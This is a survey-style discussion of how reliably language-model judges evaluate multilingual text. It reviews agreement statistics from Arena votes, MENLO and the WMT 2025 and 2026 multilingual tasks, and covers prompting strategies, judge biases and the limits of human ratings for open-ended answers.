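A judge can score one answer at a time or choose between two. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had judges score single answers. They gave the judge the question, its context and the answer, and asked whether the answer was correct or, in another version of the prompt, for a grade from 1 to 5. They also asked for a justification of one or two sentences and told the judge to ignore the answer's length.

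Kreutzer and colleagues had language-model judges choose between two responses. In the prompt, they describe a good response as one that is in the right language, completes the task, is factually correct and reads fluently. The judge writes a short comparison, then picks Response A, Response B or a tie.

Whitehouse and colleagues found on MENLO that seeing two answers together helps a judge even when it has to grade each one. GPT-4.1's grades implied the same win, loss or tie as native speakers' grades for 41.7% of pairs when it graded the answers separately, and for 59.2% when it graded them side by side. Adding three graded examples to the prompt when it graded answers separately raised agreement only to 44.0%.

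Judges also favour answers for reasons unrelated to quality. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* describes three such biases that researchers identified in English in 2023. A judge may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, because it is longer, or because the judge generated it. This last bias is a particular risk in languages that few models support, since the same model is more likely to both generate and judge the answers.

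Researchers can measure order bias by showing a judge each pair in both orders. On MENLO, GPT-6.1 picked the same answer both times in 94.6% of pairs, but the smaller Qwen3.8-27B did so in only 76.6%. Averaging over the two orders cancels a constant preference for one position, but it doesn't correct the other two biases. After averaging, Qwen's choices matched people's preferences in 74.7% of pairs, slightly more than GPT-6.1's 72.0%.

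### Agreement with Arena votes

Kreutzer and colleagues tested four judges on Arena votes from 2024. They took 200 comparisons in each of 18 languages other than English, had the judges choose between the same answers, and measured agreement with the visitors' votes by Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. To calculate it, one can code a vote for A as 1, a tie as 0 and a vote for B as −1, and square the differences between votes. Opposite votes then count as a disagreement of 4, and a tie against a win as 1. The table shows 100 invented comparisons with a judge that never calls a tie.

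| Visitor's vote | Judge picks A | Judge picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A (35 votes) | 28 | 7 |
| Tie (30 votes) | 15 | 15 |
| B (35 votes) | 7 | 28 |

The judge and the visitor picked opposite answers 14 times, and the judge picked a winner in all 30 comparisons that visitors called ties, so the average disagreement is (14 × 4 + 30 × 1) / 100 = 0.86. Two values drawn at random from all 200 votes and verdicts disagree by 1.71 on average, so alpha is 1 − 0.86/1.71 = 0.50. The judge matched 80% of the visitors who had a preference, but alpha is lower because a coin flip would have matched 50% of them and each tie counts as a partial disagreement.

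The real results were much lower.

| Judge | Average α | Languages in which it agreed best |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 6 |
| Command A | 0.26 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.25 | 5 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.20 | 1 |

If the share of ties were the same as in the invented example, an α of 0.28 would mean that the judge matched about two thirds of the clear votes. This conversion is only rough, because the real judges could declare ties.

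Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that the best judge depends on the language, just as the best metric does in translation. The counts in the table are weak evidence for this. Three equally good judges would each come first in about six of the 18 languages by chance, which is close to the actual counts. With 200 comparisons per language, each language's α is uncertain by about ±0.13. Chance is less likely to explain Aya Expanse's lower average, which covers 3,600 comparisons.

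### How much of the disagreement is noise

Careless or idiosyncratic votes and the many ties on Arena lower α even for a good judge. The rule that a perfect metric reaches the square root of the agreement between two people gives a rough idea of the effect. If two Arena visitors agreed at 0.54, as Pariksha's annotators did, a perfect judge would score about 0.73. GPT-4o's 0.28 would be the best possible score only if two visitors agreed at 0.28², or 0.08, which is hardly better than chance.

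Nobody can check this on the Arena data, because usually only one person judges each pair. The rule is also meant for correlations, and α falls further when judges and visitors call ties at different rates. Still, an agreement of 0.08 seems too low to be realistic, so noise probably explains only part of the poor result.

MENLO's ratings are much less noisy, with an agreement of 0.84 among screened native speakers, but judges' verdicts still often differ from them. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* compares GPT-6.1 and Qwen3.8-27B on these ratings with Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each possible verdict instead of text. When pairs with tied human ratings were left out, all three models picked the answer that people had rated higher 72% to 75% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. When they graded single answers, their grades had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with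 the human ones.

Whitehouse and colleagues got better results by training a judge on part of the MENLO ratings. A trained version of Llama 4 Scout reached about the same agreement as human annotators, so untrained judges had been missing something a model could learn, though some of what it learned may have been the habits of these particular annotators. The team also used a smaller trained judge to improve another model's writing, and LLM judges estimated the improvement to be 0.6 points larger than people did.

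The Arena test left out English votes, so it can't show whether judges do worse outside English. The 2023 research on English reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, but that is a raw percentage from different data. In the invented example, 80% agreement on clear votes gave an α of 0.50. Running the same four judges on 200 English comparisons would have provided a baseline.

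### Consistency across languages

If the same correct answer appears in German and in Thai, a judge should accept both. Fu and Liu tested this on reading comprehension, mathematics, translation, summarization and dialogue, using translated versions of the same material in 25 languages. They treated a judge's verdicts in each language as if they came from a separate annotator, then calculated Fleiss' kappa among these annotators without using any human judgments.

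They report an average kappa of about 0.3 and conclude that LLMs are not yet reliable for multilingual evaluation. In their detailed results, kappa averaged over the five judges and five tasks is lower, at 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, averaging 0.34 for verdicts and 0.23 for grades. Consistency was worst in languages with little training data, and neither larger model size nor Aya Expanse's multilingual training reliably improved it.

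Fu and Liu recommend a majority vote among three open models. The vote was usually more consistent than the worst of the three, but the best single model beat it on three of the five tasks with yes/no verdicts.

The study's design partly explains the low kappas. To keep the material identical across languages, Fu and Liu gave the judges only correct answers, so a good judge would label nearly all of them correct. GPT-3.5 labelled 97.7% of the reading-comprehension answers correct. When verdicts are this uniform, chance agreement is very high, as with METAL's labels for harmful content. GPT-3.5's verdicts in two languages agreed about 96.1% of the time, but chance alone would produce 95.5%, so kappa was only 0.14. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, found the same effect in their own data and call it an artefact of the chance correction.

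*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, by Fu, Liu and a third researcher, avoids the problem. Its judges checked multiple-choice answers in 23 languages, half of which were wrong. Accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. The table also repeats how often each judge matched people's preferences on MENLO.

| Judge | Same verdict as in English | Kappa over 23 languages | Accuracy | Matched people on MENLO |
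|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.8% | 0.95 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Jev | 93.4% | 0.81 | 89.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 0.63 | 82.9% | 74.7% |

Kappa is far higher than in 2025, but the models, the task and the mix of answers all changed, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from better judges. Qwen has a higher kappa than GPT-3.5 had (0.63 compared with 0.14) but lower raw agreement.

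GPT-6.1 was the most consistent judge but matched people's preferences least often. The two results come from different tasks, and they show that a judge can be reliable about facts in 23 languages without being equally good at recognising which answer people prefer. A judge could also be perfectly consistent and wrong. If it always picked the longer of two answers, it would make the same choice in German and Thai as long as translation didn't change which was longer. Consistency isn't desirable for some qualities, such as tone. A literal translation of a polite English request can sound rude in another language, and a good judge should then give the two versions different scores.

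Jev's mistakes show another weakness of testing only with correct answers. In low-resource languages, 10.5% of its verdicts were right in English and wrong in the other language, while only 1.4% changed the other way. In most of the new mistakes, Jev accepted a wrong answer that it had rejected in English, which a test without wrong answers can't detect. Jev gave the same verdict as in English for 96.8% of answers in Albanian but 77.5% in Yoruba, though both are low-resource languages.

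*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) describes a test of a judge's consistency and correctness. The test presents 419 pairs of answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, and keeps the benchmark's original labels for the better answer. Researchers can then count how often a judge changes its choice between versions and how often the change turns a right choice into a wrong one.

Agreement among several judges isn't evidence that they agree with people either. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark based on translating text out of English and back, the judges compare the original English with the English that comes back, so they don't need to know the other language. Their agreement averaged 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha. It was 0.90 for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, and 0.67 for German, although the judges gave identical scores more often for German. The German translations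 were probably nearly all good, and alpha is lower when scores vary little. The judges could also all miss the same errors, and a model might recover the English meaning from a clumsy Dzongkha sentence that a native speaker would reject.

### How many studies checked their judges

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* reviews how researchers use LLM judges outside English. It draws on a search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, as it stood in November 2025. About 650 papers mentioned LLM judges, but only 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings.

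| How the paper checked its judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Against human judgments or known correct labels, in at least one language | 23 |
| Only for consistency, for example across languages or prompts | 2 |
| Not at all | 8 |

Some of the 23 papers did not check their judge in every language they covered. One built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English, where a check was least necessary. Three of the eight papers with no check evaluated low-resource languages. One treated a judge's preferences in 18 languages, including Telugu and Yoruba, as the correct answers. Another justified using GPT-4o for Nepali by citing earlier work on its multilingual abilities.

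The papers also relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT models, which served as judges in 26 of the 33 papers and as the only judges in ten. If GPT models share a bias in some language, that bias would have affected the results of most of these papers. The search could have missed work that names a specific language instead of using words like "multilingual", and it doesn't cover papers from 2026.

For low-resource languages, the review recommends running older metrics such as chrF alongside a judge wherever references exist, because these metrics can reveal text in the wrong language variety.

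### Changing the prompt

Researchers often try to improve a judge by changing its instructions, but most advice for doing so is based on English. Mehrabi and colleagues tested nine prompting strategies with four open models in 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource. The strategies included showing example scores, asking for step-by-step reasoning, telling the judge to act as a professional translator, and translating the instructions into the language of the text. The judges gave more than a million scores from 1 to 5, mostly to human-written reference texts.

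The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of strategy for 1.2%. A further 5.6% came from the combination of the two, meaning that the same strategy affected judges' scores differently. Compared with plain English instructions, translated instructions raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's scores fell by 2.16 points.

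Gemma's gain may have little to do with language. With the plain prompt, it rated correct answers only 2.29 out of 5 on average, far below the other judges, and every other strategy brought its scores into their range. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some languages, so poor wording may have contributed to Aya's drop. But the same Yoruba instructions raised Gemma's scores by 0.76.

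Mehrabi and colleagues also compared the judges with human ratings of about 12,500 translations involving African languages, because a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. The table gives rank correlations for individual translations.

| Strategy | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as a professional | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| English instructions with a note about the language | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
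| Translated instructions | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Translating the text into English first | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Translated instructions were the best of these strategies for Gemma and the worst for Aya, with the two Qwen models in between. For Jev, the language of the instructions changed accuracy by less than half a point on both multiple-choice answers and MENLO preferences. A prompt taken from a study of one judge could therefore make another judge worse. Apart from translation, Mehrabi and colleagues had human ratings only for English summaries, so they couldn't test whether any strategy improves the judging of summaries or answers in other languages.

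They also report that step-by-step reasoning gave the most even scores across languages. The standard deviation of the languages' average scores, divided by the mean, was 0.036 for step-by-step reasoning and between 0.103 and 0.165 for the others. But they didn't use step-by-step reasoning on translation, the task with the largest differences between languages. On summaries alone, the figure was 0.021 for step-by-step reasoning and 0.025 for prompts with example scores, so most of the apparent advantage disappears.

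### Scoring models without a judge

Another approach is to give models a task they can complete only by writing understandable text in the language, then use a simple program to check whether they succeeded. *MUG-Eval* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses three such tasks, in which two copies of the same model communicate.

- **Twenty questions:** One copy knows a secret word, and the other has to find it in a list of 100 by asking up to 20 yes/no questions in the target language.
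- **Reading comprehension:** One copy has a passage, and the other has a multiple-choice question about it. The second copy can ask up to ten yes/no questions before choosing an answer.
- **Code reconstruction:** One copy describes a short program in the target language, and the other rewrites the program from the description. The new program has to pass the original's tests.

Language-identification software checks that the models use the right language. A model's score is the share of tasks it completes. The first copy answers the yes/no questions in English, so in those two tasks the models write almost nothing in the target language except the questions.

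Song and colleagues tested eight models in 30 languages. In the game twenty questions, GPT-4o succeeded 73% of the time in high-resource languages and 45% in low-resource ones, while Qwen2.5 7B's success rate fell from 15% to 3%. Some results don't follow this pattern. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash reconstructed 75% of programs in high-resource languages and 84% in languages with a moderate amount of data, so something other than skill in the language must also affect the scores.

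Song and colleagues validated MUG-Eval by comparing its results with three existing benchmarks and found correlations between 0.76 and 0.90. Two of them, Belebele and Global-MMLU, are multiple-choice, so they test understanding and knowledge rather than writing. MUG-Eval's reading task also uses Belebele's passages and questions, so a high correlation with Belebele is unsurprising. Only the third, MultiQ, tests generated text, and it relies on an LLM judge, the kind of metric that MUG-Eval is supposed to replace. The wide range of models and languages also makes high correlations easier to reach, as very weak systems did in translation.

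In a small human check, Song and colleagues examined 160 conversations between copies of GPT-4o, in English and Korean, to find out which copy had made the mistakes. Half of the conversations were failures. They found that the failures came from real problems in communication, such as questions that didn't narrow down the options. They acknowledge that they did no comprehensive human evaluation, and neither language is low-resource.

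Success is also weak evidence of good style. A model that asks blunt, clumsy questions gets the same score as one that writes like a native speaker if both find the word. Because the two copies are the same model, one may understand mistakes in the other's writing that would confuse a person. MUG-Eval can therefore help identify models that can't function in a language at all. It can't replace a judge for choosing between two answers to a user's question, because it scores models and not individual answers.

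## The WMT multilingual task: all three kinds of data together

In 2025, WMT ran a task that produced outputs, human ratings and automatic scores for the same multilingual texts. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Agrawal et al., 2025) lists research on meta-evaluation among the task's purposes. The five researchers who wrote *Déjà Vu* all helped to organise it. The organisers published the prompts, outputs and human ratings under a licence that allows reuse.

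The task covered 30 languages and had five parts.

| Sub-task | Languages | Prompts per language | How the organisers scored the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 30 | 384 | Metrics, and people for some languages |
| Linguistic puzzles | 15 | 90 | Answer key |
| Open-ended questions | 20 | 100 | People and LLM judges |
| Summaries of reviews | 14 | 350 | People and LLM judges |
| Judging outputs from the other sub-tasks | 10 to 16 | 1,520 to 3,200 | Comparison with human ratings |

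The puzzles come from the 2024 International Linguistics Olympiad, in which school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged only 36 points out of 100. Some answers are translations, which the WMT organisers scored by their chrF overlap with the official solution. They suspect that chrF is more generous than the Olympiad's judges, but they collected no human grades to check this.

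No team made a valid submission. The workload may have been one reason, because WMT (2025) required teams to enter every sub-task to qualify for human evaluation. The judging sub-task had about 92,000 prompts, and the other four had about 20,000 in total. The organisers therefore collected outputs from 20 well-known models themselves. Eight were open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the other 12 included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Some models have no outputs for some sub-tasks because of budget and access limits.

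### Adapting 100 questions to 20 languages

The open-ended questions ask for ideas, creative writing, information or professional texts. Three of the organisers wrote a few questions in English. They repeatedly gave five of these to GPT-4.1 mini or Command A, prompted it for a new one, and edited the results by hand. Forty-six of the final 100 questions mention a particular language or country, which the English originals leave blank. For example, a question about changing one thing in a country's school system asks Chinese users about middle schools in China.

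Four language models adapted every question to each of the other 19 combinations of language and script, and Google Translate produced a version for comparison. The organisers discarded any adaptation that overlapped too little with Google's version or was more than 50% longer, since the model might have answered the question instead of adapting it. From the rest, they dropped the adaptation least similar to Google's version and picked one of the others at random. People then reviewed the questions and corrected unnatural wording.

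This avoids asking Thai users about American tax returns, but the topics still come from the English list. The filter may also have removed some of the best adaptations. A version that rephrases a question freely to suit local usage will overlap less with Google Translate's output than a literal one, so the filter is more likely to drop it.

### What people rated

Human evaluation covered ten of the 20 languages and 16 of the models. Kocmi and colleagues left out the TowerPlus and EuroLLM models, which often failed to produce usable answers, and used the same 46 questions throughout because some of the others led to very long answers. That makes 16 × 10 × 46 = 7,360 answers. Each needed a score on three criteria, or 22,080 scores in total. If reading and scoring one answer took three minutes, the work would take 368 hours. (The number of judging prompts, 2,256 per language, implies 47 questions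 and 7,520 answers.)

The three criteria were naturalness, instruction following and coherence, each on a scale from 1 to 7. For naturalness, 7 means that a native speaker might have written the answer, 5 that it has noticeable flaws that don't hinder understanding, and 1 that it is incomprehensible or in the wrong language. An answer in the wrong language also gets a 1 for instruction following, but the coherence scale has no language requirement. A well-organised English answer to a Czech question could therefore score 1 on the first two criteria and 7 on coherence.

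| Model | Naturalness | Instruction following | Coherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.94 | 6.24 | 6.20 | 6.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80 | 6.25 | 6.22 | 6.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.57 | 6.10 | 5.95 | 5.87 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 5.10 | 5.73 | 5.75 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.82 | 5.56 | 5.26 | 5.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.88 | 4.49 | 4.43 | 4.27 |

The ten best models were within 0.26 points of one another on average. Every model scored lowest on naturalness, and naturalness scores varied most between models.

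For the summaries, models read several reviews of a product or restaurant, usually in more than one language, and summarised them in a given language. In 86% of cases, none of the reviews was in the language of the summary. In each language, people rated 306 summaries, one by each of 17 models for each of 18 sets of reviews. They rated them for naturalness, coherence, faithfulness (whether the reviews support what the summary claims) and coverage (whether it includes the main points).

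As in the translation task, the organisers chose inputs for which the models' outputs differed widely. The annotators knew English and the language of the summary, and Gemini 2.5 Flash translated reviews in other languages into English for them. Their faithfulness scores therefore depend partly on those translations. If Gemini 2.5 Flash mistranslated a review and Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary contained the same error, the annotators could have missed it.

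The published summary scores are preliminary. Ratings for Turkish and Swedish had not arrived when the organisers wrote their report, so the averages cover 12 of the 14 languages.

### How well the judges agreed with people

The organisers gave LLM judges the same scoring guides as the annotators, with a separate prompt for each criterion, and asked for a number without an explanation. To evaluate the judges, they used pairwise accuracy for whole systems and, for single outputs, the accuracy measure that credits correct ties.

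| Judge | Open-ended answers: systems | Open-ended answers: single outputs | Summaries: systems | Summaries: single outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Claude 4 | 0.95 | 0.56 | – | – |
| Command A | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
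| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

In comparisons of whole systems, random guessing would score 0.50, but many of the pairs were easy. For open-ended answers, the four weakest models averaged 5.21 or less and the other 12 averaged at least 5.53. Of the 120 pairs of models, 48 include one from each group. A judge that got those 48 right and guessed the other 72 would score 0.70 on average, and four of the 13 judges scored lower. For summaries, a judge that could separate the three weakest models from the other 14 but guessed the remaining pairs would score about 0.65, only about 0.06 below Mistral 7B's 0.71.

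GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 did much better than this baseline. In a single ranking of 16 models, an accuracy of 0.95 means about six wrong pairs, which a judge would get by placing just one model six positions too high. The differences among the top judges are therefore too small to show which is best.

The accuracy of 0.57 on single answers is harder to interpret because it counts correctly predicted ties. If people gave equal scores to 40 of 100 pairs, one judge could reach 0.57 by predicting all 40 ties and ordering only 17 of the other 60 pairs correctly, while another could predict seven of the ties and order 50 pairs correctly. The second judge would be far more useful for choosing the better of two answers.

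If the organisers calibrated ties as they did for translation, the results limit how common ties could have been. Calibration can always choose a threshold so large that every pair counts as a tie, so no judge can score below the share of pairs that people tied. The lowest accuracy on naturalness was 0.40, so people tied at most 40% of pairs. GPT-4.1 scored 0.54 on naturalness, which is at least 14 points better than calling every pair a tie. Its scores therefore carry real information about quality, but they are far from reliable for judging single answers.

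All 13 judges were least accurate on naturalness, where the best score was 0.55. Judges may be poor at telling whether text sounds native, but people may also have given fewer equal scores on this criterion, which would leave fewer ties for judges to predict. For summaries, the judges' average accuracy ranged from 0.42 on faithfulness to 0.46 on coherence. Missing unsupported claims is a particular problem in summaries because readers who haven't seen the reviews can't spot them either.

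GPT-4.1 also scored summaries far too generously. It gave a perfect 7 to nearly all the outputs of four to nine models, depending on the criterion, while people gave even the best model an average of 6.05. If a judge gives nine of 17 models a 7 every time, it can't rank the two models in any of the 36 pairs those nine form. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the judges' high accuracy on whole systems partly reflects irrelevant features of the text, but the easy pairs are a simpler explanation for at least some of it.

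The judges also scored their own outputs. Favouring those outputs could make strong models look like better judges than they are and weak ones look worse. People ranked GPT-4.1 first for open-ended answers, so if it always put itself first, it would be right in all 15 pairs that include it. Mistral 7B came last, so the same habit would make it wrong in all 15 of its pairs. The published data could be used to check this by leaving out each judge's own outputs, but the organisers report no such analysis.

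They also don't report how well annotators agreed on open-ended answers or summaries, so readers can't tell how close 0.57 is to the best possible result.

### Egyptian Arabic and other differences between languages

The automatic ranking of translations into Egyptian Arabic was also wrong about well-known language models. A combination of five metrics gave Mistral Medium an average rank of 1.4 and GPT-4.1 1.6, where 1 is best. But annotators gave Mistral Medium 36 out of 100, less than half of GPT-4.1's score. Kocmi and colleagues again mainly blame the use of Modern Standard Arabic.

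They report that the automatic ranking also missed DeepSeek V3's weak Serbian translations, but it partly reflected them. DeepSeek's automatic rank was 4.5 for Serbian in Cyrillic, much worse than its 1.6 for Russian.

LLM judges made the Arabic mistake to very different degrees. The next table shows their soft pairwise accuracy on translations from English. A judge with no useful information would score about 0.5.

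| Judge | Italian | Icelandic | Egyptian Arabic | Maasai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Claude 4 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Command R7B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The five judges were almost equally good in Italian. In Egyptian Arabic, Llama 3.1 8B and Command R7B did so much worse than chance that they must have preferred many of the translations people rejected. Testing Command R7B only in Italian would not have revealed this. Even the best judges did poorly in Maasai, but the human ratings there were unreliable.

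On single translations into Egyptian Arabic, nine of the 12 judges had the same accuracy, 0.37. They probably ranked the translations so poorly that calibration got the highest accuracy by calling every pair a tie. In that case, 0.37 would be the share of pairs that humans rated as ties.

Egyptian Arabic also divided the models most in the human ratings of summaries.

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Japanese | Egyptian Arabic |
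|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.79 | 6.22 | 5.44 | 5.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.68 | 5.93 | 5.71 | 5.56 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.57 | 6.07 | 5.24 | 4.90 |
| TowerPlus 72B | 5.58 | 5.69 | 5.22 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.04 | 4.76 | 3.58 | 2.71 |

TowerPlus 72B was about as good as DeepSeek in Spanish and Japanese but scored 2.49 in Egyptian Arabic. The organisers call Japanese the most challenging language, although their own scores average higher for Japanese (5.1) than for Egyptian Arabic (4.1). Across languages, output was less natural when models used the wrong language or dialect or left quotations from the reviews untranslated. Some developers had not trained their models on all the languages, which lowers some models' averages.

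Each model's score in one language comes from only 18 summaries. If the standard deviation of the summaries' scores were 1 point, the average would be uncertain by about half a point either way. This helps explain why the organisers found no significant differences between models in Italian, even though their averages ranged from 4.58 to 6.17. The small samples also make the data much better for testing a judge over all languages together than in any one language.

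### The 2026 edition

The second edition aimed instead to study ways of building small multilingual models. WMT (2026) limited systems to fewer than 10 billion parameters and listed three sub-tasks: answering questions about a document, summarising, and answering open-ended questions. Judging was no longer a sub-task. Teams could choose which sub-tasks and languages to enter, and at least seven teams took part.

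The test covered 24 languages, including Yoruba, Haitian Creole and Central Kurdish, which were not in the 2025 task. It had 12,775 prompts, 2,359 of them open-ended, according to *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026), a report from one of the teams.

The size limit makes the outputs less useful for testing judges of the strongest models. In 2025, people rated open-ended answers from five models under 10 billion parameters, and those models took the last five places. Human ratings may also cover fewer systems, because WMT planned to use both automatic and human evaluation but give priority to each team's main system if money was short. One system from each of seven teams would form 21 pairs of systems, compared with 120 in 2025.

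The official score for open-ended answers comes from three LLM judges, which decide by majority whether an answer meets set requirements. Sant and colleagues' system, a further-trained version of Qwen3-8B, scored 91.4 in English, 65.9 in Turkish and 47.8 in Finnish, and averaged 62.4 over all 24 languages. These results fit the subtitle of the organisers' 2026 findings, "Small models are not yet polyglots". But the scores alone can't show how much of the gap between English and Finnish comes from worse answers and how much from the judges working differently in the two languages.

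Sant and colleagues also scored their system with another judge, Gemma 4, which ranked the ten languages they had focused on in almost the same order as the official judges did (a rank correlation of 0.95). All of these judges are language models, and the team didn't compare Gemma's scores with human ones.

Automatic methods gave less consistent results on whether the extra training had helped. On open-ended questions in the other test languages, Gemma's average score fell from 2.93 to 2.83 out of 5. On a different set of open-ended questions with reference answers, BERTScore rose in all 27 languages tested, including those outside the ten. Both results could be right, since the two tests used different questions and settings. But training on reference-style answers could also make a model's wording closer to the references without improving its answers, and only human ratings of the same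 outputs could show which happened.

In *PSK at WMT 2026 MIST*, another entrant, Pulipaka (2026), compared three versions of a small model on 794 open-ended questions. One version scored highest on the automatic metrics, with a chrF of 28.41. Another had a chrF of 27.96, but it gave better answers to the longer questions that Pulipaka checked by hand and reached the length limit less often. Pulipaka submitted this version as the main entry and the other two as variants.

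Some of the training data for these versions came from the 2025 open-ended questions, so new answers to those questions from models trained on them no longer show how well the models handle unfamiliar questions.

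## Does the translation method fit open-ended tasks?

WMT's 2025 multilingual task proved that researchers can collect outputs, human ratings and automatic scores for chat answers and summaries as well as for translations. It is less clear that agreement with people is as good a test of a metric there as it is in translation. The argument for using the translation method depends on four premises:

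- The people who rate the outputs share criteria of quality.
- They can still see the differences between models.
- A score means the same thing in every language.
- A metric that agrees with people about today's models will also agree with them about the next ones.

### Do raters share criteria of quality?

A translation can be checked against its source text. If "Donnerstag" becomes "Tuesday", anyone who knows German can see the error. Many chat answers have no such standard. If someone asks for advice about a dull job, one answer might give practical steps and another sympathetic questions. Two careful readers can prefer different answers without either being wrong. If researchers treat this disagreement as noise and average the scores, an answer that half the readers love and half dislike can get the same average as one that everybody finds mediocre.

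Kreutzer and colleagues concede that open-ended tasks may be more ambiguous than translation and that some translation methods may not transfer equally well. But they argue that benchmarks for multilingual models are moving towards tightly defined tasks that need expert knowledge, such as coding and mathematics. This is a weak defence of the method, because a program can often check code or a mathematical result, so these tasks have less need for a metric that imitates human judgment. People also still ask chatbots for advice and wedding speeches, and those tasks remain just as ambiguous.

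Rating separate criteria is a better answer to this objection. Readers who prefer different answers about the dull job may still agree that both are fluent and that one ignores part of the question. MENLO's native speakers, using detailed scoring guides, reached an agreement of 0.84 on chat answers, while WMT's annotators for English–Japanese translation had a correlation of 0.28. These are different statistics and cover different ranges of quality, but open-ended ratings clearly don't have to be noisier than translation ratings.

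Someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts. In Kocmi and colleagues' 2025 ratings of open-ended answers, Llama 4 Maverick was ahead of Qwen3 235B on naturalness, 5.73 to 5.57, but behind on instruction following, 6.02 to 6.13, and coherence, 5.93 to 5.99. With equal weights, Qwen3 has the higher average, 5.90 to 5.89. If naturalness counts double, Maverick leads by 0.04. Both gaps are tiny, but collecting more ratings could not show which weights are right. Translation has the same problem, since the penalties in MQM are also a choice. Testing a metric on each criterion separately avoids that choice.

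When the goal is to measure overall preference, researchers can keep the whole spread of opinion instead of one average. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) uses a measure that compares the distribution of human ratings with that of a judge's ratings. The choice of measure can change which judge looks better. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer A. A judge that always picks A agrees with 60% of them. A judge that picks A at random 60% of the time agrees with only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), although it reproduces the split exactly. A developer choosing one answer to show everybody needs the first judge, while one who wants to know how divided users will be needs the second.

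### Can people still see the differences?

The best models in WMT's open-ended ratings were nearly tied, and ties in Arena votes have become more common. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example from Arena's mathematics leaderboard. Arena reports a rank set for each model, the range of ranks that the votes don't rule out. In October 2026, the top model's rank set ran from 1 to 29, and the top five models' rank sets contained 27 ranks on average.

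If the differences are only small, collecting more votes will reveal them. When people prefer the better model's answers 60% of the time, about 100 votes are typically enough for a 95% confidence interval to exclude an even split. At 52%, it takes about 2,400. That may not be worth the money, since users would hardly notice such a small difference. Kreutzer and colleagues argue that researchers should first find out which differences matter to people and then adapt the metrics to those differences.

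More judgments don't help if raters can't recognise the better answer. Someone without legal training may prefer a confident, well-organised answer that cites the wrong law. If such raters pick the correct answer only 45% of the time, thousands of extra judgments will make the wrong ranking look certain. A metric tested against these judgments will also appear more accurate when it scores confident wrong answers above correct ones. Translation researchers had this problem when less expert raters ranked a good human translation below machine output.

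Hiring experts can work for open-ended tasks too. *EuroExec* (2026) had experts evaluate language models on decisions that European executives face, and found that even frontier models fell short of expert judgment. So experts could still see what the models lacked on these tasks.

Experts can also judge some answers that they couldn't have written. A programmer who failed to find a bug can run someone else's fix and see that it works. Judging is harder when checking an answer takes as much skill as producing it, or when nobody will know for years whether it was right, as with a business strategy. In those cases the ratings mostly measure how convincing experts find an answer, and agreement with the ratings shows only that a metric measures the same thing.

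### Do scores mean the same in every language?

In this invented example, separate groups of native speakers rate two models from 1 to 7.

| Model | Finnish raters | Hindi raters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| B | 4.7 | 5.7 |

Model A is better than model B by half a point in both languages. But the table can't show whether A writes better Hindi than Finnish. The Finnish raters may give one point less for the same quality. In that case, A is equally good in both languages.

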